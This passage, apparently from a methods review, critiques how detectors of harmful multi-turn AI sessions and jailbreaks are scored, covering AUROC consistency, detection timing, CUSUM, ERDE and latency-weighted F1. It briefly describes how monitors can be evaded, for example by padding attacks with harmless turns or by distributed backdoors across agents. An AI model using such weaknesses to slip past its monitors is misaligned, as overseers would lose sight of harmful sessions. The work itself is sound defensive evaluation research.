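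A less obvious check compares an AUROC with the false-positive rate at 90% detection. If the highest threshold that catches at least 90% of harmful sessions also flags every benign one, at least 10% of the harmful sessions must score no higher than the lowest-scoring benign session. The AUROC is at most 0.90 if those harmful sessions all score below every benign session. Ties count half, so it could reach 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 if they all tied with every benign session, but it can't be higher than that on the same data.

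More generally, if detecting at least a share d of harmful sessions requires a false-positive rate of f, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − f × (1 − d) / 2.

The AUROC is also at least d × (1 − f), because the detected harmful sessions outrank all the benign sessions below the threshold. Statisticians have used points on a ROC curve to bound the area under it since at least 2003, according to *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026).

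The next table applies the upper limit to five results from Mishra and colleagues. "Human-written" means their Human-CRA-Transfer test, and "length-matched" means their comparison of CoSafe attacks with 132 ShareGPT chats of the same length.

| Detector and test | Reported AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% detection | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, human-written | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
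| CRA-Net without length penalty, length-matched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| CRA-Net, length-matched | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.977 |
| Llama Guard 3, human-written | 0.695 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| CRA-Net DA, human-written | 0.929 | 0.153 | 0.992 |

The first three pairs are impossible if both figures in each pair come from the same scores on the same sessions. With an AUROC of 0.997, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate at 90% detection could be at most 6%. In the third pair, an AUROC of 0.992 would limit the false-positive rate to about 17%, but the reported rate is 45%.

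*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains that a numerical contradiction of this kind shows conclusively, as a statistical test cannot, that either the scores are wrong or the reader has misunderstood the experiment. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) runs similar checks on measures such as accuracy and F1.

One possible explanation is that the threshold was carried over from other data. A threshold that catches 90% of attacks in one dataset might flag every session in another, harmful or benign. Detection on the second dataset would then be 100%, which can happen at any AUROC. This could explain the first two pairs if "at 90% detection" describes how Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold rather than the detection rate it achieved. However, they state that they computed the false-positive rates for the human-written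 test on that test's own sessions, which would rule out this explanation for Qwen3Guard.

They explain that nearly all of CRA-Net's scores without the length penalty were close to 1, which doesn't affect the AUROC. But that shouldn't affect the false-positive rate at 90% detection on the same sessions either, because it also depends only on the order of the scores. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the classes perfectly, however close together the scores are. Rounding could still cause the contradiction if the threshold had fewer decimal places than the scores and fell slightly below all of them.

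A reporting error is also possible. In another test, the text reports that CRA-Net DA flagged no ShareGPT chats at the original benchmark's threshold, but the corresponding table gives 60%. Publishing the detection rate measured on the test sessions beside each false-positive rate would show whether a carried-over threshold was responsible. Publishing the session scores would let readers recalculate both rates.

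## Measuring how many turns pass before detection

The true-positive rate at a fixed threshold measures the fraction of harmful sessions a detector catches, but not how soon it catches them. Timing is hard to measure because researchers disagree about which turn to start counting from. Some harmful sessions also never raise an alarm, so they have no detection turn.

### Four ways to count

*Turns-to-detection* is the turn number of the first alarm, counted from the start of the session. *Detection delay* is the number of turns from the onset turn to the first alarm. The *lead* is the number of turns from the first alarm to the turn in which the harm happens. The *fraction of the session elapsed* is the turn number of the first alarm divided by the total number of turns. An operator wants a long lead and low values of the other three.

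In the running example, suppose the harm happens in the last turn of each harmful session. With θ = 0.5, the four measures are:

| Session | Turns-to-detection | Detection delay | Lead | Fraction elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| P2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| P3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Turns-to-detection needs no labels for individual turns, but it depends on the attacker's speed as well as the detector's. P3's alarm comes last partly because its harmful pattern begins only at turn 4. Detection delay corrects for this but depends on where the evaluator places the onset. Operators need to know how much time they have to step in, and the lead comes closest to measuring that.

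An alarm with a lead of zero, raised in the same turn as the harm, can prevent the harm only if the detector runs before the reply. Yan and colleagues' detector, SafeDream, runs before each reply, so its alarm can still come in time. Lin and colleagues' forecasting system, RECAST, runs after the reply, so they count a warning only if it comes at least one turn before the harm.

A detector may give early warning more because the attack is slow to do damage than because the detector is fast. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied an attack that spreads over several cooperating agents and does its damage only after their run has ended. Their detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks with a median of 12 steps left, and runs in the collection averaged 14 steps. It flagged almost no run before the attack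 left its first trace. An equally fast detector would give almost no warning of an attack that did its damage one step after its first trace.

The fraction elapsed puts short and long sessions on one scale, but a session's total length is unknown until it ends. Turns after the alarm also lower the fraction. If the user in P2 had chatted for four more turns after the alarm, the fraction would have fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though the alarm came at the same turn.

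### One name for several measures

Papers give these measures overlapping names, and high values are good for some and bad for others.

| Source | Name | What it counts | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrethsen and colleagues | Mean turns to detection | Turns from the start to the first alarm | Low |
| Farooque and colleagues | Time-to-detection | Days from onset to the first alarm | Low |
| Yan and colleagues | Detection lead | Turns from the first alarm to the first harmful reply | High |
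| Lin and colleagues | Mean lead turn | Turns from the first alarm to the first safety failure | High |
| *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) | Earliness | Fraction of the session elapsed | Low |

Mishra and colleagues use "time-to-detect" for more than one of these measures. They define it as the mean number of turns remaining before the labelled onset, but they describe CRA-Net's result of 1.83 as turns before the end of the session. Elsewhere they recommend minimising time-to-detect and interpret an increase of about 0.4 turns as a later warning. If the measure counts back from the end, an increase means an earlier warning, and minimising it would favour the latest possible alarms.

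Which detector looks faster depends on the definition. In the eight-turn sessions, CRA-Net's figure of 1.83 would mean an average alarm at about turn 6 if turns are counted back from the end, or before turn 2 if they are counted from the start. CRA-Net DA, at 3.65, is faster than CRA-Net if turns are counted from the end and slower if they are counted from the start.

Mishra and colleagues' results on CoSafe, where every harmful session has three turns, don't fit either reading. At most two turns can remain after an alarm, but one value in their table is 2.06. Another is 0.23, which is too low for a turn number counted from 1. Counting back in single messages, six per session, would allow both values, but Mishra and colleagues don't describe counting this way.

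An evaluator can remove this ambiguity by also reporting the result for a rule that flags every session at turn 1. In eight-turn sessions, that rule would score 1 if the measure counts turns from the start and 7 if it counts turns remaining.

### How missed sessions distort the mean

If the threshold in the running example rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the detector flags P1 one turn later, at turn 3, still flags P2 at turn 4, and now misses P3. The mean over the sessions it catches falls from 4.0 to 3.5 even though it flags no session earlier, because the mean no longer includes P3, which had the slowest detection.

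Albrethsen and colleagues report a mean of 3.12 turns to detection for Qwen3Guard and 4.24 for DeepContext, but Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks, while DeepContext caught 83%. They suggest that Qwen3Guard's mean looks better than it should because it mostly catches obvious attacks. But low recall doesn't always lower the mean. Azure Prompt Shield caught the fewest attacks of the ten detectors (11%) and had the highest mean (8.00). The means are not comparable because each covers a different set of attacks.

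Average leads have the same problem. RECAST's average lead of 2.41 turns covers only the 88.3% of harmful sessions that it warned about in time. Lin and colleagues publish both figures, so readers can calculate the average warning across all harmful sessions, which is 0.883 × 2.41 = 2.13 turns if late and missing warnings count as zero.

Yan and colleagues average the lead over all attack sessions, but their formula gives no value for a session without an alarm. SafeDream missed 11.3% of the attacks on their main benchmark. They report that it raised the alarm earlier than each of eight other detectors in 93.9% to 98.9% of attack sessions. This comparison must leave out at least some of the sessions SafeDream missed, because it caught only 88.7% of the attacks and can't have been earlier in the others.

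The earliness measure in *When Evidence is Sparse* can give a good score to a detector that misses nearly every harmful session. It averages only over sessions with an alarm, and equals 1, the worst possible value, if there are none. A detector that flagged one harmful session in a hundred, at the first of ten turns, would score 0.1.

### Keeping missed sessions in the count

A cumulative detection curve avoids these distortions. It plots the share of all harmful sessions that the detector has flagged by each turn, so missed sessions stay in the denominator and the curve levels off at the true-positive rate. For the running example, the curves are:

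| Threshold | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The curve for 0.65 never rises above the curve for 0.5, so the higher threshold did not speed up detection. The same kind of curve can start at the onset turn and plot the share of sessions flagged within zero, one or two turns of it.

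*TERM* (2026) reports six points on such a curve for a jailbreak defence that monitors a model as it generates a reply. It counts generated tokens instead of turns, and its thresholds are meant to flag at most 5% of benign sequences within 32 steps. By step 32, one version of the monitor had flagged 77.3% of the attacks, and a simpler measure called attention entropy had flagged 75.1%. The main difference between them was that the first flagged attacks earlier, which the final detection rates alone don't show.

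When a single number is more convenient than a curve, the median detection turn works if missed sessions count as "never". In the running example, the lower threshold raises alarms at turns 2, 4 and 6, while the higher one raises them at turns 3 and 4 and never raises the third, so the median is 4 for both. The median no longer makes the higher threshold look faster, but it also doesn't show that this threshold misses P3. The median is "never" for any detector that catches fewer than half of the harmful sessions, including four of the ten that Albrethsen and colleagues tested.

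Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the median and 90th percentile of turns to detection, along with the share of harmful sessions never detected. The 90th percentile suits their procedure poorly because they set thresholds to catch 90% of harmful sessions, which puts it on the boundary between the latest alarms and the misses. One more or one fewer detected session could change it from a turn number to "never".

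The evaluator can also calculate a mean up to a fixed horizon H, in which any session without an alarm by turn H counts as H. With H = 8, the running example has a mean of 4.0 at the lower threshold and (3 + 4 + 8) / 3 = 5.0 at the higher one, so the ranking is now correct. With H = 6, the means are 4.0 and 4.3, because missing P3 counts the same as flagging it at turn 6. The horizon therefore sets the penalty for a miss, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

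Among detected sessions, Qwen3Guard takes fewer turns on average than DeepContext in the results of Albrethsen and colleagues, but a horizon of ten turns, which counts each missed session as 10, reverses that order. If all their alarms came by turn 10, the mean would be 0.83 × 4.24 + 0.17 × 10 = 5.2 for DeepContext and 0.36 × 3.12 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.5 for Qwen3Guard.

### Alarms before the onset

A rule that raises an alarm at turn 1 of every session catches all the harmful sessions and has the best possible turns-to-detection, but it also interrupts every benign user. In the running example, its average lead is 3.3 turns and its average detection delay is −2. Hu and colleagues describe the aim of early detection as high accuracy with the earliest possible first alarm on jailbreaks. Without the accuracy requirement, this rule would be the ideal detector.

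An occasional premature alarm is harder to notice. If P3 had a stray score of 0.6 at turn 1, then with θ = 0.5 its detection delay would be −3, and the mean over the three sessions would improve from 1.0 to −0.67. That one score would make the detector appear to anticipate attacks. Replacing negative delays with zero would give a mean of 0.33, which is still better than the 1.0 without the stray score.

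Speech researchers count premature alarms as errors. *Less can be More* (2026) tests systems that detect when a person has finished speaking, where a premature response interrupts the speaker. A detection up to 50 milliseconds early counts as correct with zero delay, and anything earlier counts as a false alarm. The paper reports the shares of premature first detections and misses, and the median delay of correct detections.

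An evaluator of harmful sessions could do the same with a tolerance of one turn. Some tolerance is reasonable because onset labels are uncertain. In the experiment by Pramod and colleagues, for example, many of the apparently premature flags came one message before the labelled window. In the altered example, the evaluator would then report one premature alarm, no misses and a median delay of half a turn over the other two sessions.

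To check whether alarms before the onset of harm are due to chance, an evaluator can compare their rate with the false alarm rate in benign sessions over the same number of turns. If the detector flags 5% of the sessions in each set, the early alarms are probably chance. If it flags 20% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the benign ones, the early turns probably differ between the two sets. That difference might be an early sign of harm, in which case the onset label is too late, or it might be unrelated to harm.

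A longer lead doesn't always mean better forecasts, even in a forecasting system. RECAST raises an alarm when it estimates a high enough probability of harm within the next three turns. At its lowest tested threshold, 0.3, the average lead was 3.32 turns, so some warnings must have come more than three turns before the harm. Those forecasts were wrong, because the harm didn't occur within the three turns they covered. The warnings might still be useful to an operator, since those sessions did turn harmful.

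### Comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates

Lowering a detector's threshold can make its alarms earlier but never later, so almost any detector can be made faster by accepting more false alarms. When Lin and colleagues lowered RECAST's threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, its average lead rose from 2.07 to 3.32 turns, and the share of benign sessions with a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 18.6%.

A difference in timing between two detectors may reflect only their thresholds. Mishra and colleagues measured time-to-detect at a session false-positive rate of 0.8% for CRA-Net and 29.2% for CRA-Net DA. With such different rates, the time-to-detect figures couldn't show which network detects attacks faster, even if it were clear whether higher or lower values meant faster detection. The precision figures of Albrethsen and colleagues also imply different false-positive rates, about 3.5% for DeepContext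 and 1.8% for Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard might catch more attacks, and catch them earlier, at a lower threshold.

The comparison is still conclusive if one detector raises alarms earlier and has fewer false positives. SafeDream simulates possible continuations of a conversation before deciding whether to raise an alarm. When Yan and colleagues removed the simulation, the average lead fell from 1.11 to 0.53 turns and the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 10.2%, so the simulation clearly helped. When they removed CUSUM instead, the lead rose to 1.49 turns, but the false-positive rate also rose, to 13.8%. Lowering the threshold on the complete system might have had the same effect, so we can't tell from this result whether CUSUM makes detection slower or faster at a given false-positive rate.

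To compare detectors fairly, an evaluator sets each one's threshold to give the same session false-positive rate on the same benign sessions, then plots their cumulative detection curves. *Less can be More* plots false alarms against delay for every threshold, which also shows whether the detectors rank differently at different false-positive rates.

### The limit set by session length

No alarm can come after a session's last turn, so short sessions produce low averages. Consider a detector that ignores the conversation and raises an alarm with a probability of 10% at each turn:

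| Session length | Sessions flagged | Mean turn of first alarm in flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 34% | 2.4 |
| 8 turns | 57% | 4.0 |
| 20 turns | 88% | 7.2 |

In eight-turn sessions, this useless detector has the same mean turns-to-detection as the running example's detector at θ = 0.5. Its mean would be even lower on a benchmark of four-turn sessions. Turns-to-detection from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their sessions have similar lengths.

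Similarly, detection delay can't exceed the number of turns after the onset. In P2, the onset is turn 3 of 4, so any detector that flags the session at or after the onset has a delay of 0 or 1. In MTID, harmful sessions end at the onset, so late alarms are impossible. An evaluator who controls the sessions could continue each one for the same number of turns after its onset, so that late alarms are possible.

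Session length affects coverage as well as timing. RECAST warned in time about 79.4% of harmful sessions with up to three turns and 93.2% of those with eight or more. Its false-alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 19.3% over the same range. Lin and colleagues attribute the better coverage to richer context. But they used the same threshold for all lengths, so part of the improvement may come from longer sessions having more chances to raise an alarm.

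Attackers can also lengthen the delay by adding harmless turns. If an attacker inserts a harmless question between consecutive harmful requests, a detector that reacts to the third harmful request will have twice the delay in turns, although the attacker has gained nothing. Counting the harmful requests before the alarm, instead of all turns, would avoid this.

### Sessions that end before an alarm

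When a harmful session ends without an alarm, the detector might have raised one if the session had continued. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, treats such a case as *censored*, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes each censored session until it ends. At each turn, it divides the number of first alarms by the number of sessions still running with no earlier alarm, then subtracts the result from 1. The product of these values through turn t is the estimated share of sessions that would still have no alarm after that turn.

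Suppose the running example includes a fourth harmful session, P4, which ends after turn 2 without an alarm. With θ = 0.5, one of the four sessions raises its first alarm at turn 2, one of the remaining two at turn 4, and the last at turn 6.

| | By turn 2 | By turn 4 | By turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four sessions flagged | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |

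The first row gives the share of sessions that the detector flagged. The second estimates the share it would have flagged if no session had ended early, assuming that P4 would have continued like the others.

That assumption is reasonable if P4 ended for a reason unrelated to its content, such as the evaluator's log stopping at midnight. It is wrong if P4 ended because the attacker had obtained the answer, which statisticians call a competing event. No later alarm could then have prevented the harm, so the session is a miss, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 100% would not show this. Automated attacks often stop as soon as they succeed, as they did in PsychoPass, so the plain share is usually the right choice for them.

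The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If an older filter ends the most obvious attacks, the sessions that continue are harder to detect than the ones it removed. The Kaplan–Meier curve would then underestimate how quickly the new detector would flag attacks without the older filter. Evaluators should record why each session ended, because they can't tell from the alarm times alone which of these cases applies.

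When benign sessions vary in length, the same method can estimate the probability of a false alarm in a 20-turn session, using data from shorter sessions for the early turns. This assumes that long and short sessions have similar scores while both are running, which the evaluator can check by comparing scores in their first few turns.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms since the 1950s, in a field now called quickest change detection. They assume that measurements follow one distribution, f₀, until an unknown moment and another, f₁, afterwards. They try to minimise the delay in detecting the change for a given rate of false alarms. They usually express that rate as γ, the average number of measurements before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

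E. S. Page introduced CUSUM for industrial inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). In the version that later theory covers, each measurement xₜ adds a logarithm to the running value instead of sₜ − k:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ))).

The logarithm is positive when the measurement is more probable after the change than before it. George Moustakides proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that no rule with the same γ has a shorter expected delay in the worst case. Gary Lorden defined this worst case in 1971 to cover every possible moment of change and every possible sequence of measurements before it. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that both distributions are known.

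For large γ, the expected delay is about ln(γ) / D, where D is the average value of the logarithm after the change. Suppose D = 1 and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 turns, which is a false alarm in slightly under 1% of eight-turn sessions. The expected delay is then about 7 turns, so most eight-turn sessions would end before the alarm. With D = 3, it would be about 2 turns. The approximation is rough for such short delays, but it shows that a detector needs strong evidence from each turn to be useful in a short conversation. Accumulating weak evidence works better in long agent runs.

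The proof that CUSUM is optimal does not cover SafeDream, although Yan and colleagues cite Page and Moustakides and describe CUSUM as provably optimal. Each of SafeDream's turn scores comes from the model's internal state after it processes the whole conversation up to that point, so the scores are not independent, and adding them counts early evidence more than once. SafeDream can also raise an alarm based on simulated continuations, which CUSUM does not do.

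SafeDream also subtracts a different amount from each score than the version Moustakides analysed does. In that version, the average step before the change is negative, which keeps pulling the running value back to zero. SafeDream subtracts the average benign score, so the average step in a benign session is zero. Because the running value can't fall below zero, chance variation tends to push it upwards, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of turns. Long benign sessions would then raise more false alarms than short ones. Subtracting somewhat more than the benign average would restore the downward pull.

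The theory's measure of false alarms also suits an endless stream better than separate sessions, most of which never turn harmful. Albert Shiryaev's 1963 version assumes a known probability distribution for the moment of change and limits the probability of an alarm before it. That probability is closer to the share of harmful sessions with a premature alarm, but an operator would have to know how often and how early attacks begin.

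Whether CUSUM is faster than a simpler rule on real conversations therefore has to be measured. In the running example, the maximum rule needs a threshold above 0.6 to avoid all false alarms. At 0.65 it flags P1 and P2 at turns 3 and 4 and misses P3. CUSUM with k = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 0.45 also has no false alarms, and it flags P1, P2 and P3 at turns 3, 4 and 6. Its mean detection turn over flagged sessions is worse than the maximum rule's (4.3 compared with 3.5), but its cumulative detection curve is never lower and ends at 3/3 instead of 2/3.

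## Combining accuracy and earliness in one number

Ranking dozens of detectors in a competition, or searching automatically for the best settings, requires a single score for each candidate, which a cumulative detection curve doesn't provide. Researchers looking for early signs of depression in social media posts have developed two scores that combine accuracy with earliness, and others now apply them to conversations. In the depression research, a user's posts correspond to a session's turns.

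### The early risk detection error

*A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (Losada and Crestani, 2016) introduced the early risk detection error (ERDE). It gives each session a penalty and averages them, so a lower ERDE is better.

| Session | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No alarm | 0 |
| Benign | Alarm | c_fp |
| Harmful | No alarm | 1 |
| Harmful | First alarm at turn k | lcₒ(k) |

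These are the usual settings; the general formula also allows other costs for harmful sessions. The cost of a correct alarm depends on a deadline, o:

lcₒ(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)).

An alarm at the deadline has a penalty of 0.5. Whatever the deadline is, the penalty is 0.12 two turns before it and 0.88 two turns after it. With o = 50, the penalty is 0.007 at turn 45 and 0.993 at turn 55. ERDE with that deadline scores alarms at turns 1 and 45 almost the same, and it scores any alarm much later than turn 50 as a miss.

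In the running example with o = 5, the threshold of 0.5 raises alarms at turns 2, 4 and 6, which cost 0.047, 0.269 and 0.731. The total is 1.047 plus c_fp for the false alarm in N2. The threshold of 0.65 has no false alarm, but its alarms at turns 3 and 4 and its miss of P3 cost 1.388 in total. The lower threshold is therefore better if a false alarm costs less than 0.341, and the higher one is better if it costs more. (ERDE divides both totals by six, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

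eRisk, an annual competition that has used ERDE since 2017, sets c_fp to the share of positive cases in the test set. In 2017 that was 52 of 401 users, or 0.13, a price at which the lower threshold would win. But half of the sessions in the running example are harmful, so the same rule sets the price at 0.5 and the higher threshold wins. Adding benign sessions to a test set makes each false alarm cheaper, although interrupting a harmless user does the same damage as before.

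ERDE can also give a detector that misses people about the same score as one that finds them late. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, trained a small network to decide when to raise the alarm, aiming for the lowest ERDE with o = 50. In a test on 179 users, 20 of them depressed, a fixed threshold found all 20 with 17 false alarms. The trained network missed three and raised 16 false alarms, yet its ERDE was slightly better, at 0.0267 against 0.0274. This would happen if the fixed threshold found three users so long after the deadline that ERDE penalized each as much as a miss. Its one extra false alarm would then account for the remaining difference.

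### Criticisms of ERDE

In the 2017 competition, entrants received each user's posts in ten equal batches. For someone with 2,000 posts, the first batch contained 200, so even a decision after that batch came long after a deadline of 5 posts. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, calculated the effect on ERDE. A perfect classifier that decided after the first batch would score 10.60%. A classifier that found only the 18 depressed users with the fewest posts, and missed the other 34, would score 10.61%. A perfect classifier that waited for all the posts would score 12.97%, the same as one that flagged nobody.

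Papers also use the name ERDE for different formulas. In the version that Farooque and colleagues used for early signs of cognitive decline, the penalty for detection on day d is 1 − e^(−d/o), and the printed formula has no penalty for false alarms. They report scores of 0.022 for o = 100 and 0.011 for o = 200, with an average detection time of 2.3 days. These scores are close to 2.3 divided by o, so they add very little information beyond the average detection time.

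### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, identified several problems with ERDE and proposed latency-weighted F1 instead. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor, and higher is better:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty over the detected harmful sessions

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed.

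An alarm at turn 1 has no penalty, and the penalty rises towards 1 as the alarm comes later. The evaluator chooses p, usually so that the penalty is 0.5 at the median session length. When sessions are long, this penalty rises much more gradually than ERDE's, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a weight for false alarms.

For the running example, suppose the penalty reaches 0.5 at turn 5, which is close to the median session length. This gives p = ln(3)/4. At θ = 0.5, F1 is 0.857 and the median alarm comes at turn 4, so the speed is 0.610. At θ = 0.65, F1 falls to 0.8 but the speed rises to 0.671. The next table compares the two thresholds with a rule that raises an alarm at turn 1 of every session. The ERDE columns give total costs with o = 5.

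| Rule | ERDE cost, c_fp = 0.5 | ERDE cost, c_fp = 0.13 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 1.547 | 1.177 | 0.523 |
| θ = 0.65 | 1.388 | 1.388 | 0.537 |
| Alarm at turn 1 in every session | 1.554 | 0.444 | 0.667 |

The higher threshold has a better latency-weighted F1 than the lower one, although its F1 is worse and none of its alarms come earlier. Its speed improves only because the median, like the mean turns-to-detection, leaves out the missed session. ERDE at least adds a penalty for that session.

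The third row is more worrying, because a rule that ignores the conversation and flags everybody has the best latency-weighted F1. It also has the best ERDE whenever the penalty for a false alarm is below 0.445. The lower threshold has a better ERDE than the higher one only when that penalty is low, and flagging everybody is then better than using either threshold.

Something similar happened in MentalRiskES 2025, a competition to find Spanish-speaking users at high risk of a gambling disorder. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) lists results for 160 test users, 83 of them at high risk. The entry with the best ERDE at o = 5 ranked 27th on the main measure, F1 averaged over both classes. Its published scores match those of a rule that flags every user at the second message.

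| | Accuracy | ERDE, o = 5 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures matching "flag everyone" | 0.519 | 0.274 | 0.677 |
| Thompson and Errecalde's winning entry | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.506 |

The winning entry had a worse ERDE than flagging nobody, which would have scored 0.519. It waited for ten suspicious readings before flagging anyone, so every correct alarm came after the deadline. The highest latency-weighted F1 of the 38 entries was 0.685, barely above the score for flagging everyone. The task was unusually hard, since even the winner was right only 57% of the time, and a weak detector gains little by waiting. But in many benchmarks of harmful sessions, about half the sessions are also harmful, and flagging everything gives a latency-weighted F1 of 0.667, so an evaluator should publish that score beside the detector's.

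When every detector is fast relative to the chosen p, the speed factor has almost no effect. In the official 2026 results for Chiu's five entries, the median alarm came between rounds 8 and 14 and the speeds were all between 0.95 and 0.97, so latency-weighted F1 was only 3 to 5% below F1. The entry with the highest F1, 0.73, had the worst ERDE of the five.

Latency-weighted F1 uses a median, so it is also unaffected by how slow the slowest detections are. If P3's alarm had come at turn 60 of a much longer session instead of turn 6, the speed at θ = 0.5 would be the same for the same p.

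### One deadline for short and long sessions

Both scores count turns from the start of the session, so they treat equally well-timed alarms differently. With o = 5, an alarm at the last turn of P1 gets a penalty of 0.119, although it comes a turn after onset. An alarm at P3's onset gets a larger penalty, 0.269, because that onset is at turn 4. If harm began at turn 12 of a 20-turn session, an alarm at that turn would get a penalty of 0.999, about the same as a miss. To score well on that session, a detector would have to raise the alarm before the harm began.

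Trotzek and colleagues proposed replacing the turn number in ERDE with the percentage of the user's posts read so far. This treats short and long histories alike, but they kept the steep penalty function, which now rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within about ten percentage points. With a deadline of 50%, all three alarms in the running example at θ = 0.5 would get a penalty of about 1, because the earliest comes two-thirds of the way through its session. Trotzek and colleagues also point out that latency-weighted F1 has the same problem as the original ERDE, because its penalty depends on the absolute number of posts.

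Thompson and Errecalde suggest giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. If a test set has onset labels, the simplest way to do this is to replace k with the detection delay and count premature alarms as errors.

### Grooming detection in chats

Online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, resembles the harmful sessions discussed so far because the early messages can look like any friendly chat. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, found that researchers could not measure earliness with the existing data. The most widely used collection, PAN12, split chats wherever the participants paused for more than 25 minutes, left out segments of more than 150 messages, and did not keep the rest in order. An alarm at the tenth message of a segment might therefore have come at the tenth message of the real chat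 or the thousandth. Another collection had 497 complete grooming chats, with adult volunteers posing as children, but no harmless chats.

Vogt and colleagues combined complete grooming chats with harmless segments from PAN12. They measured speed on the complete grooming chats, which averaged about 2,000 messages. For F1, they cut the grooming chats into segments too, because they had no complete harmless chats. Their latency-weighted F1 therefore multiplies a speed measured on complete chats by an F1 measured on segments. Neither number measures the false-positive rate for complete harmless chats, a gap they acknowledge.

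They also had trouble choosing p. The usual convention would have set the penalty to 0.5 at the median length of a grooming chat, 1,055 messages, which they considered far too late. They chose p so that the penalty reached 0.5 at message 90 instead. By that point the median chat contained about 20 grooming messages, but this number varied greatly between chats.

That choice largely determined the gap between the detectors' scores. The base version of BERT, a language model they trained to classify windows of messages, had an F1 of 0.89, and its median alarm came at message 18. The large version had an F1 of 0.88 and a median alarm at message 54. With the penalty reaching 0.5 at message 90, their latency-weighted F1s were 0.81 and 0.67. With the usual convention, they would have been roughly 0.88 and 0.86.

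An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, objected that this kind of scoring rewards premature alarms, because any alarm in a grooming chat counts as correct. They used existing labels for individual messages and counted an alarm as correct only if it came at a message in which the predator introduced sexual topics or tried to arrange contact. They first trained their detector, SCoRL, as a classifier on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train it when to raise the alarm.

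The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones. The published precision and recall imply the counts in this table.

| Detector | Grooming chats flagged | Flagged at a risky message | Harmless chats flagged | Latency-weighted F1, any alarm | Latency-weighted F1, risky messages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, following Vogt and colleagues | 69 | 15 | 252 | 0.244 | 0.062 |
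| Classifier trained on message labels | 69 | 22 | 40 | 0.489 | 0.211 |
| SCoRL | 68 | 59 | 56 | 0.401 | 0.365 |

The classifier scores higher than SCoRL when any alarm counts, but SCoRL scores clearly higher when the alarm has to come at a risky message. The older scoring gave the classifier credit for 47 alarms at messages labeled harmless. Those alarms are mistakes only if the labels are right, and an attentive reader might reasonably become suspicious while a stranger is still collecting personal details.

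The new scoring is also flawed, because it counts a badly timed alarm as a false positive but not as a miss. The classifier's recall is therefore still 1.000, although only 22 of its 69 alarms were well timed. The speeds are the same under both kinds of scoring, so premature alarms apparently still count towards speed.

An and colleagues treated the harmless segments as complete chats. These average 36 messages, while the grooming chats average 2,050, so length is a far larger confound here than in CoSafe. A detector with a random 1% chance of raising an alarm at each message would flag 30% of harmless chats with 36 messages and practically every grooming chat with 2,050. The near-perfect recall in the table is therefore weak evidence of skill. SCoRL's false-positive rate of 0.5% also applies only to very short chats. If its false-alarm risk per message stayed the same and false alarms were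 independent, SCoRL would flag about 24% of harmless chats with 2,050 messages.

F1 also changes with the share of positives. When An and colleagues kept only 690 of the harmless chats, SCoRL's latency-weighted F1 for well-timed alarms rose from 0.365 to 0.509 with no change to the detector.

### Comparing whole accuracy–earliness curves

*When Evidence is Sparse* evaluates detectors without choosing one deadline or one threshold. It covers five collections of dialogues and agent runs, including customer support, appointment booking and the use of software tools. The detectors predict whether the task will fail, not whether anyone will come to harm, so an agent that completed a harmful task would count as a success. In one collection, for example, a conversation fails if one person doesn't persuade the other to donate to charity.

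Three language models read each failed session in full and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. Highly relevant turns made up 5% to 11% of the total, and the first of them came 59% to 84% of the way through on average. In a 20-turn session, that would be between turns 12 and 17, far beyond an ERDE deadline of 5 turns. The models judged with hindsight, although human ratings of 50 sessions showed the same pattern. Harmful sessions may differ, especially when an attacker states the aim at the start.

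For each detector, the study varies the threshold or another setting and plots accuracy against the average fraction of the session elapsed at the alarm. It then summarises each curve by its *hypervolume*, which is the area of the region containing all points with lower accuracy and later alarms than at least one point on the curve.

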